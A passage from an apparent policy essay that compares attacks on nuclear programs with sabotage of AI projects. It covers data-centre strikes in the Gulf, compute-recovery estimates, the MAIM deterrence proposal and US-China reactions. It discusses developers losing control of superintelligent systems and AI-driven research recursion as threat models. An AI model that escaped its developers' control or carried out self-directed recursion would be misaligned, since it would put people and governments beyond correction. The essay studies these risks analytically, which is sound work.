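Defenders of unilateral force reply that vetoes may block the Security Council even when the danger is real. Russia and China can protect Iran whatever it does, and the United States can protect Israel. Asking the Council for approval also warns the target, who can then move equipment out of the building, as Syria probably would have done if Israel had asked for permission to bomb its secret reactor. Buchanan and Keohane's coalition of democracies would avoid the veto but would still lose surprise, and Russia and China would have little reason to accept its decisions.

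This reply is a strong criticism of the Council, but it does not show that governments do better on their own. In 2003 the Council refused to approve a war against a nuclear program that did not exist. Most members were unpersuaded, so the veto was not the only obstacle. The danger of paralysis is a better argument for settling some decisions in advance than for acting alone. The 2015 agreement did this by providing for sanctions to return without a vote, but no group of states has yet agreed to anything similar for the use of force.

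### What made some attacks easier to accept

No attack on a nuclear program has had everything that might have made it acceptable. The table compares six of them.

| | Had the target broken an obligation? | Evidence shown beforehand | Council approval | Aims | Later accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | none proved | little | no | one reactor | condemned, paid nothing |
| Iraq, 1991 | yes, by invading Kuwait | the invasion was plain to all | yes | free Kuwait, then disarm Iraq | reports to the Council |
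| Iraq, 2003 | yes, over disarmament | much, but mostly wrong | disputed | replace the government | national inquiries |
| Syria, 2007 | yes, but proved later | shown to the United States, not the IAEA | no | one reactor | none |
| Iran, June 2025 | yes | none of a decision to build a bomb | no | nuclear program; Israel also hit missiles and commanders | none |
| Iran, 2026 | yes | disputed | no | included a change of government | none so far |

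A target's breach of its obligations strengthens the attacker's case but has never been enough to justify an attack. The IAEA's finding in June 2025 that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations gave Israel a better argument than it had for bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981. But the usual remedy for such a breach is a report to the Security Council, and Israel attacked the day after the finding.

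Limited aims seem to have made a larger difference. The raid on one Syrian building drew hardly any protest, and several European leaders tolerated the strikes of June 2025 despite their unease. A war that seeks to overthrow a government is much harder to present as the enforcement of a nuclear treaty. The first attacks of the 2026 war killed Iran's supreme leader (D'Alessandra 2026). Narrow aims also let other governments judge an attack by whether it did what the attacker had promised.

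UN Security Council approval did more than any other justification to bring in money, troops and inspectors, but the only clear example followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Evidence that outsiders could check would have been valuable in every case, especially in 2003, when inspectors were already in Iraq and asking for more time.

Accountability after the event has been the weakest of all. Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war reported in 2016, 13 years after the invasion, and had no power to punish anyone. The UN did make Iraq pay for invading Kuwait. In 1991 the Security Council set up a commission that collected more than $50 billion from Iraq's oil revenues for the victims and made the last payment in 2022. But Iraq had lost that war and had no veto on the Security Council.

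## Would AI development be easier or harder to stop than a nuclear program?

A large AI project would probably be easier to find and damage than a nuclear program, but harder to set back for long. Training a leading model takes large buildings full of expensive chips. However, the trained model is a file that its owner can copy, the same kinds of chips serve millions of ordinary customers, and researchers keep finding ways to get equal results with fewer chips. Outsiders also struggle to judge how far a developer has got, so an attacker might strike too late or hit a project that posed no danger.

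| | Nuclear weapons program | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker has to destroy | the plants that make bomb material, and the material itself | chips and data centres, and every copy of the trained model |
| What outsiders can see | reactors, but not always centrifuge halls | large data centres, but not the progress inside them |
| What recovery requires | new plants, often with foreign help | new chips, or better methods that need fewer chips |
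| What knowledge survives | published physics and the experience of a few specialists | published methods, the skills of staff at many companies, and the model |
| Who owns it | governments | mostly companies |
| What else depends on it | little, apart from power reactors and research | banking, payments, online services and some military systems |

### Large buildings and few suppliers

A large AI data centre is harder to bury than the centrifuges Iran put inside a mountain. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes data centres as large, fixed and costly sites that depend on local power and water. A rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, and nearly all of that electricity becomes heat that the operator has to remove. New "megacampuses" will concentrate even more computing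 power in a few places.

Operators have protected data centers against intruders but not against drones and missiles, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*. Joe Dominguez, who runs the energy company Constellation, asked Axios who would insure a $20 billion building in the Middle East when a $5,000 drone could destroy it.

The chips come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced. A supplier can refuse to help rebuild after an attack, as France did after the Osirak raid. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so a Chinese developer that lost its chips would have more trouble replacing them than an American one would. The Chinese developer could still buy from China's own chipmakers, but their products are less advanced.

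### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war on Iran began, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. Debris from another strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against the public cloud, meaning computers that a company rents out to many customers. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

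AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. The attack disrupted banks, payment services and consumer businesses across the region. Cloud companies normally protect customers by keeping backup capacity at nearby sites, but this failed because the attack damaged several sites at once (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* described the damage as moderate and the disruption as extensive.

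The repairs took longer than the word "moderate" suggests. AWS warned within days that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The buildings were still out of action in mid-September, more than six months after the strikes, when the company announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, each a group of data centres with its own power supply. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, and it gave no date for restoring service, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. But most customers had already restarted their work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

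These sites served commercial users, so we can learn little from the strikes about halting a leading AI project. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings, and suggests that Iran wanted to do harm, cause disruption and send a message. An AI developer might also find it harder than a bank did to move its work elsewhere. Training a leading model can take more than 100,000 chips working together, and the head of one of Amazon's partner companies told Haranas that spare capacity was scarce. But Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so it lost only a small part of what it owned. Stopping a developer of that size would take a far larger attack, and if the developer were American or Chinese, the attacker would be bombing a country with nuclear weapons.

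By September the Emirates was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Iran responded in much the same way to the sabotage at Natanz. The heat would make underground data centres an expensive way to protect AI chips, but a government that expected more attacks might pay for them.

### What would survive

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. A trillion weights take up one or two terabytes, depending on how precisely the developer stores each one, and would fit on a portable drive. To eliminate a model, an attacker would have to find every copy. Developers have a reason to keep few copies, since a rival might steal one, but fear of an attack would give them a stronger reason to keep more. Iran's highly enriched uranium also seems to have survived the bombing, but uranium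 cannot be copied, and each kilogram can go into only one bomb.

The surviving weights need chips to run on. A developer that lost most of its data centres in an attack would still have its best model, but it could only use it for fewer tasks at once and would struggle to train a better one.

Killing specialists would probably achieve less against AI development than it might have in Iran, where few people knew how to build a reliable bomb. Many AI methods are public, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on leading models, some spread over many sites. Employees also move between companies and take their knowledge with them.

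The civilian economy would also provide a reserve of chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the total, but much of that was used to serve cloud customers or recommend posts and videos. A government that thought its security depended on AI could order companies to hand over these chips after an attack. Iraq had no comparable stock of civilian centrifuges in 1981.

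To remove this reserve, the attacker would have to hit businesses that have nothing to do with advanced AI, and it might not know which ones. RUSI points out that cloud companies do not publish who uses which building and can move work between regions. An attacker that does not know what a building is for cannot distinguish military from civilian targets or weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain, both of which the laws of war require.

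Private ownership could help or hurt an attacker. A company may abandon a project if investors or insurers withdraw, while a government determined to get a bomb can ignore them. But the company's own government may treat the attack as an attack on the country. After the Gulf strikes, the CSIS commentary urged the United States to adopt that policy. The government might take over a commercial project and fund it for military use, or start a secret program, as Saddam did after Osirak.

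### How long recovery might take

The computing power needed to get a given result from an AI model keeps falling as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put test results for many models on a single scale and estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A developer that loses chips can therefore make up for them by waiting for better methods.

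Suppose an attack leaves a developer with a share *r* of its compute, and that efficiency improves by a factor *G* each year. After *t* years the developer can do *r* × *G*^*t* times as much as it could just before the attack. It is back at its former level when this equals 1, so

*t* = ln(1/*r*) / ln *G*.

If a developer loses 90% of its compute, *r* is 0.1. With *G* = 6, it regains its former effective level in ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.29 years (15 months), even if it adds no chips. Without the attack, it would have kept improving during those months, so it also reaches every later goal about 15 months late.

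Other estimates of *G* are lower, which means recovery takes longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several, including one based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a hard science test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

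| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Recovery after losing 50% | After losing 90% | After losing 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, many tests combined | 6-fold | 5 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| Price of running models at a fixed score | 3.2-fold | 7 months | 24 months | 47 months |
| Training compute for a fixed result, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8 months | 28 months | 56 months |
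| Compute to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 30 months | 59 months |

Each of these rates is uncertain. The 90% range around the 3.2-fold figure runs from about 1.5-fold to almost 7-fold a year, so recovering from a 90% loss could take anywhere from 14 months to more than five years.

All these recovery times are also too short if losing compute slows research, which it probably would. Developers use much of their compute for experiments, and increasingly to run AI systems that help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of compute for either use as a possible constraint on progress. In the sixfold case, if losing 90% of its compute halved a developer's research speed, its methods would improve about 2.4-fold a year and recovery would take 31 months. At a quarter of the original speed, recovery would take just over five years, and the developer would keep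 falling further behind where it would otherwise have been until it replaced its chips.

A more basic problem is that past gains in efficiency may have depended on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability* attributes a factor of about 2,700 out of a total gain of 6,930 to changes of this kind, which leaves only about a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years that did not depend on scale. At that rate, a developer that lost 90% of its compute and never added more would need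 about 25 years to make up the loss.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a reason to doubt such a long delay. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used to train two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Half of them would have been possible even if every developer had been limited to eight advanced chips. Barnett expects that compute caps alone would not dramatically slow the discovery of better methods, though the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled each year. A developer under attack could also improve its models by adopting methods that others published.

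New chips would change the result far more than any of this. Suppose the developer had been on course to triple its compute within a year and deliveries continued as planned after the attack. It would have 70% of the planned compute by the end of the year and, at the sixfold rate, would regain its former effective level in about four months. To cause a long delay, an attacker would have to keep new chips from arriving for years. Bombing alone is poorly suited to that, and the attacker would need the cooperation of the countries that make the chips.

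### How well outsiders can follow progress

Under the proposal known as MAIM, states would deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. AI Frontiers argues that governments would watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. AI Frontiers also argues that a breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it, that work at many laboratories is hard to follow, and that a rival could mistake spying for theft or preparation for an attack.

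A false alarm and a missed breakthrough would both be dangerous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might think China was racing towards superintelligence and attack. If China instead found a much better design for its models, American agencies might not notice. Western intelligence agencies made both kinds of mistake about Iraq's weapons programs.

Evidence from late 2026 strengthens the argument that chips are a poor guide to progress. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, published data on its Claude models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Laws in California and New York use that number as the threshold for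 a frontier model. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding the threshold in any single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so an attack on a rival's compute would set back its research, even though measuring that compute reveals less about the rival's progress than it used to.

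Users of the forum LessWrong immediately argued about what this meant for international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that a pause enforced by monitoring large computing clusters would fail if smaller, unmonitored clusters could train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had described most of its models, not necessarily the strongest, and that the most dangerous abilities might still need more compute. We do not know how much. If Nesov is right, large clusters remain worth monitoring, but the compute needed would fall each year as methods improved.

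Even a developer's own measurements of its models can mislead, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure uranium in kilograms and know roughly how much makes a bomb. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that laboratories limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss could therefore have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

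Kaplan also disclosed three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored 186.3 on the same index, while Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4. A rival that judged the company by its products would have underestimated it. Even access to the company would not remove all the uncertainty. In October Anthropic let METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about them. Anthropic then removed most of the best evidence from the published report to avoid helping its competitors.

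AI work is still more open than Iraq's secret enrichment program was. Companies sell their models to the public, and anyone can test them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposes to publish regular figures on the share of its research that AI performs and on how it divides its compute. But companies choose what to disclose, and a developer that expected rivals to attack once it made enough progress would have a strong reason to stop disclosing that progress.

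### What a delay would be worth

Stopping the leading developer would do little to stop everyone else. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual gap at about four months.

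If an attack delays the leader by *d* months and the next developer is *g* months behind, the attack delays the first dangerous system by *d* or *g* months, whichever is smaller. With a gap of three months, setting the leader back 15 months delays that system by only three. The true gap may be larger, because companies have private models more advanced than their public ones, and followers might slow down without a leader to learn from. But to gain the full 15 months, the attacker would have to set back every developer within 15 months of the leader, and no attack could take back weights that people have already downloaded.

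The attacker's own AI work matters even more. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor to keep a hostile government from getting a bomb, and Israel's own nuclear program made no difference to that aim. A government that fears only a rival's power could think about AI the same way, and would count any lead it gained as a benefit. But if the danger is that developers lose control of a very capable system, it can come from the attacker's laboratories too. If the United States were ahead, set China back by 15 months and carried on as before, it would build the dangerous system just as soon as it would have without the attack.

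A longer lead could still help if the leader used it to be careful, since a company with a rival three months behind cannot pause for long without losing its lead. There is a little evidence that a developer would do this. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait at least six weeks before training its next frontier model, to work on alignment and on protecting its weights. Anthropic did this voluntarily, with competitors close behind. But it is only one company, and six weeks is about a tenth of the 15 months in the example.

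An attack would also change how both sides used the delay it caused. The attacker would expect retaliation and might want military uses of AI sooner. The bombed developer would be trying to catch up with less compute, probably at smaller sites its government kept secret, and would have little compute to spare for making its models safe.

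## Would states be safer if they threatened each other's AI projects?

Attacking a strong rival's AI project could start a war and might gain only a few months. A threat would be much less dangerous if it worked, and Hendrycks and colleagues based MAIM, their proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage, on that hope. Threats between strong rivals have sometimes led to talks, but they have a much worse record of stopping weapons programs. Governments that expected an attack have often hidden their work.

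### How MAIM would work

MAIM's first premise is that a superintelligence in one country would endanger all the others. If the developer kept control of it, its government might gain weapons nobody else could resist. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the government might be able to disarm other countries' nuclear forces. If the developer lost control, its own country would be in danger too. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expected it to succeed or fail.

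The second premise is that states could stop a rival's AI project, because data centres and chip supplies are easy to disrupt and most laboratories have weak defences against foreign spies. Hendrycks and colleagues think an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so a state that tried to protect its project this way would fall behind.

Rivals would respond in steps. They would first spy on the project, then secretly degrade it, as Stuxnet degraded Iran's centrifuges. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, they might threaten things unrelated to AI. Governments would discuss these steps in advance so nobody mistook limited sabotage for the start of a war. They would also build data centres far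 from cities and let others check that a large one was not part of a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues go further and say that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI powers. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that this confuses a prediction with a recommendation. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on their article that MAIM is both, since AI projects are vulnerable today and governments should keep them vulnerable as the technology changes. But a state that can attack may choose not to, as the United States did with China's nuclear program in 1964, so the ability to attack is not enough to create a working threat.

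The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, but the two work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must not do | launch a nuclear attack | make a bid for superintelligence |
| What its rival threatens | to destroy it in return | to wreck the project |
| When the rival acts | after the attack | before the project succeeds |
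| What has to stay vulnerable | both countries' populations | both countries' AI projects |

Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence reliable, such as an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and a near-certain response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard because MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and they compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That comparison is better but discouraging, because years of Israeli and American threats did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. The attack that followed seems to have delayed the program by only months, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

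### Would the threat deter a determined state?

Whether a state speeds up its work on AGI depends on how it weighs the benefit of being first against dangers such as losing control of the system or provoking a war. RAND researchers built a game-theory model of this trade-off. A threat of sabotage should make racing less attractive, but Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers doubt the threat would be enough to stop it. They argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so a state might as well try.

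A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let *V* be the value to a state of finishing the project, and *a* the chance that a rival attacks and stops it. Let *D* be any further damage from the attack, beyond the loss of the project. If giving up is worth 0, trying is worth

(1 − *a*)*V* − *aD*,

so the threat deters the state only if *a* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *D*).

| Further damage, compared with the value of finishing | Chance of a successful attack needed to deter |
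|---|---|
| none | certainty |
| one-tenth as large | more than 91% |
| equal | more than 50% |
| 9 times as large | more than 10% |
| 99 times as large | more than 1% |

Nuclear retaliation belongs near the bottom of the table, so a small chance of it can be enough to deter a government. Sabotage of a single project belongs near the top, but past sabotage has mostly caused delays of some months. Few governments would therefore believe that a rival had a 91% chance of stopping them for good.

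Rehman and his colleagues overlook that a state giving up only its most dangerous work keeps its data centres and its ordinary AI business, while a state that is bombed may lose both. That makes *D* larger. But MAIM's first premise makes *V* larger still. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the world, a government that wanted it might accept the loss of many data centres for a reasonable chance of success. The rival could threaten something bigger than data centres, but then it would be threatening ordinary war against a nuclear power.

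Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that kept going. Limited sabotage would show the state how alarmed its rivals were and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. Rivals could also reserve their threats for the riskiest methods, which would encourage the state to use safer ones. This last use is the most promising, because a state that can still make good AI by a slower route has less to gain from the dangerous one. But the new method may be harder to monitor, as Iraq's was after Osirak.

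### Would a rival dare to attack?

A state might also doubt that its rival would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. An anonymous attacker might escape retaliation, but if the United States and China were the only serious contestants, Washington would suspect China when an American project failed mysteriously, and might blame it for an accident. The threat can also deter only a developer who believes that China is willing to act, so China would have to advertise its willingness while hiding its part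 in any particular attack.

How much risk a government would accept depends on what it believes about AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims. The first, that superintelligence would bring domination, may be wrong. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the leader's advantage might stay small, that a rival might steal the model, or that well-protected nuclear forces might still deter a country with better AI. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. According to the paper, an AGI would have no reliable way to reach systems that aren't connected to outside networks.

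A defender of MAIM answered Wildeford and Delaney that only the gap between countries matters, and that a lead of a few months could become a very large gap if AI began to improve itself quickly. That might be right, but a government would have to be fairly sure of it before risking a war. Suppose, for illustration, that China's leaders see a 60% chance that an American project will reach superintelligence soon. If it does, they see a 60% chance that it will give the United States a decisive advantage, and if that happens, a 50% chance that the United States will threaten China's survival. The overall chance of such a threat is then 18%. Sabotage with a 50% chance of stopping the project would reduce that by nine percentage points, so it would be worthwhile only if it carried less than a 9% risk of an equally terrible war.

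If leaders instead put each of the three figures at 90%, sabotage would remove about 36 percentage points of danger, and they might accept a grave risk of war. Anyone who expected the developer to lose control would also choose high figures, since American good intentions would not reassure them. One government could therefore tolerate a project that another would go to war to stop. Kennedy and Robert Johnson, who worked in the same administration, disagreed in much the same way about China's program.

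Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to lead to cooperation. The closest precedent between nuclear powers is from 1969, when Soviet pressure brought China to talks. But those talks were about a border, and China kept its nuclear weapons. A threat against an American or Chinese AI project would have to achieve much more, because it would be meant to make a government give up the project itself.

### Where would states draw the line?

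Both sides in a nuclear crisis know what a nuclear attack looks like. But AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step should trigger an attack. They call this a "salami slicing problem", after the tactic of taking something in pieces, each too small to seem worth a fight.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves rather than by assisting people. They accept that a vaguer threshold, such as "AGI", would not work, but they argue that a threat need not be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid.

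The power grid example is weaker than it looks, because no rival may have wanted to take down the grid in peacetime. A blackout is also easy to notice, but a laboratory's handover of research to AI might not be, because it could happen gradually while people still approved experiments they no longer fully understood. Close allies can also disagree about where to draw the line. With Iran, American analysts waited for a decision to build a bomb, while Israel acted on Iran's growing ability to build one.

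Even officials with good access to a project would struggle to tell whether it had crossed the line. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which an American company asked for government help after passing a threshold it said amounted to AGI. The participants also had to judge the technical claims behind the timetable of a Chinese "moonshot" program. They wanted the government to understand leading AI work much better, at home and abroad. METR's researchers had a similar problem when they studied Anthropic's research from the inside.

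David Abecassis of MIRI argued that if a recursion took only days or weeks, rivals would have no time to react once it began. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, and that better monitoring would allow governments to agree on an earlier line with a wider margin. But a few months may still be too short for intelligence agencies. The CIA misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by almost two years, and an error half that size could be as long as an entire recursion.

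Hendrycks and Khoja also reply to the argument, published in AI Frontiers, that governments cannot see rivals' progress well enough to know when to act. They say poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous. That is true, but a government that has promised to attack at a certain point has an extra reason to act on a doubtful report, because if it waits, its rival may conclude it was bluffing.

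### Would threats bring inspections or drive the work into hiding?

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that governments will come to prefer inspections to a secret race. Each government would let the others see its AI projects and would keep those projects vulnerable to attack, and the threat of sabotage would enforce any limits they agreed on. They argue that no wary government would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect cheating and stop it.

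Rivals have chosen to stay vulnerable before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles, which left their cities exposed to retaliation. The treaty lasted 30 years. But neither side expected to enforce it by bombing the other's cities. The exposed cities gave both sides a reason not to attack, whereas under MAIM a rival may actually attack a vulnerable project.

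States have usually accepted inspections only with some confidence that the inspectors' reports would not be used to choose bombing targets. Iran says it now lacks that confidence, and India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear sites only under a promise not to attack them. Under MAIM, a developer would be showing more of its project to the governments that had threatened to destroy it. It might accept inspections if those governments promised to attack only after a clear violation, but it would have to trust them to judge violations fairly.

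A developer that did not trust its rivals would protect itself, which is also dangerous under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardened its project against attack and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could consider stronger measures. But a state that only feared attack would also harden its project. An outsider cannot tell from Iran's tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, for instance, whether the government is planning aggression or expecting more bombs.

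Protection against a rival government would also be hard to separate from other security. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for developers to guard their weights against theft by terrorists. Better guards and secure networks would also hamper the foreign spies MAIM depends on.

A state can reduce a rival's lead without destroying anything by stealing its AI model. Soviet spies did something similar in the 1940s when they copied American bomb designs. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counts theft as a mild kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between countries. It would probably carry less risk of war than bombing. But theft helps only if the danger is domination by one country. If the danger is that someone loses control of the AI, theft leaves two governments with a dangerous system instead of one.

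### An American proposal and the reaction in China

The idea of attacking Chinese AI projects reached a wider public in August 2026 through a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is close or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. It examines how the United States and China might behave in four phases, from a race that neither has won to a world in which both have AGI.

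Its recommendations are more cautious than some of the coverage suggested. One is to hold an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from developing AGI. Another is to "prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". Others include talks with China about AI and a better way of tracking progress towards AGI.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, focused on the most drastic options, including strikes on Chinese data centres. He quoted Stokes as writing that a state that was behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stuxnet gives the claim about retaliation some support, since Iran did not respond with open force. But Iran was much weaker than the United States and lost only machines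 it could replace. A government that believed its AGI would decide the balance of power might react very differently to losing it.

CNAS also concludes that building AGI would not "automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a government would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If that conclusion is right, a country that fell behind would have more time to respond and less reason to attack before it knew what its rival's AGI could do.

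An exercise could even make an attack less likely. In 1963 and 1964, the people who most closely examined the plans to attack China's bomb program became some of the best-informed opponents of using them. But they worked in secret, so Chinese leaders did not have to respond publicly. Stokes's report drew a reply within days of its release from Hu Xijin, a retired editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* with a large online following.

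Hu wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war. He argued that it should respond by striking American bases and data centres in Asia and the Pacific, and by firing a long-range missile with a conventional warhead at the United States. American commanders who saw the missile coming could not be sure that it wasn't nuclear. Hu also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, and hoped it would reach that number faster than the Pentagon expects. He insisted that he did not want a war and that a firm response would help prevent one.

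Hu stressed that he was writing as a private citizen, so we can't infer from his article what China's government would do. But the article does show how a proposal meant to restrain one technology can become an argument for building more of another. Hu also noted that officials on both sides had avoided discussing such a showdown in public. If so, MAIM can hardly be a settled understanding between the two governments, since neither has told the other what would lead it to attack.

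Hu also quoted an American critic, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who called an attack extremely reckless because it could start a war between two nuclear powers. According to Hu, Stokes himself accepted that such an attack might lead to full-scale war. China's foreign ministry said around mid-September that spreading stories about an AI threat was in nobody's interest (China Military Online), though it may not have been responding to Stokes's report.

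The two governments have also begun to talk. CNAS notes that their presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks. Axios reported that, after another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help if a data centre failed and its owner suspected sabotage, whether or not either government adopts MAIM.

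### Safety without the threat of attack

Some strategists want the United States to make itself harder to hurt instead of threatening its rivals. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Assurance means convincing a rival that one's own progress will not threaten its survival. That is hard for a government that is growing stronger, but promises have sometimes worked as well as military strikes. The 1994 agreement with North Korea lasted much longer than the time by which the 2025 strikes on Iran seem to have set back an Iranian bomb. The agreement collapsed over secret enrichment, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's point that a halt needs good verification.

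In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue for resilience. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI industry better able to survive an attack and preparing defences against new weapons that a rival might develop with AI. They draw on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry stabilised as each side came to believe it could survive a first strike with enough force left to retaliate. A government that trusts its defences can wait longer before deciding that a rival's progress is intolerable.

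Rideout conflicts with MAIM. Spare data centres and well-protected networks would help the United States survive an attack on its AI industry, but they would also make a dangerous American project harder to stop. China might not believe they were only for defence. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher version, in which the United States would also hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear lines and agreed steps.

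The choice between these strategies depends partly on which danger a government fears most. Frelinger and Mueller do not try to slow progress towards AGI, so their plan would do little to keep an American or Chinese laboratory from losing control of its own system. MAIM at least gives outsiders a way to interfere with a reckless project. But if both governments fear that kind of accident, each also has a reason to limit its own laboratories, and can start doing so without threatening anyone. According to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the race between them is likely to intensify as AGI comes closer, so the longer they wait to agree on such limits, the harder the limits would be to keep.

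## Does the record count against one actor stopping everyone else?

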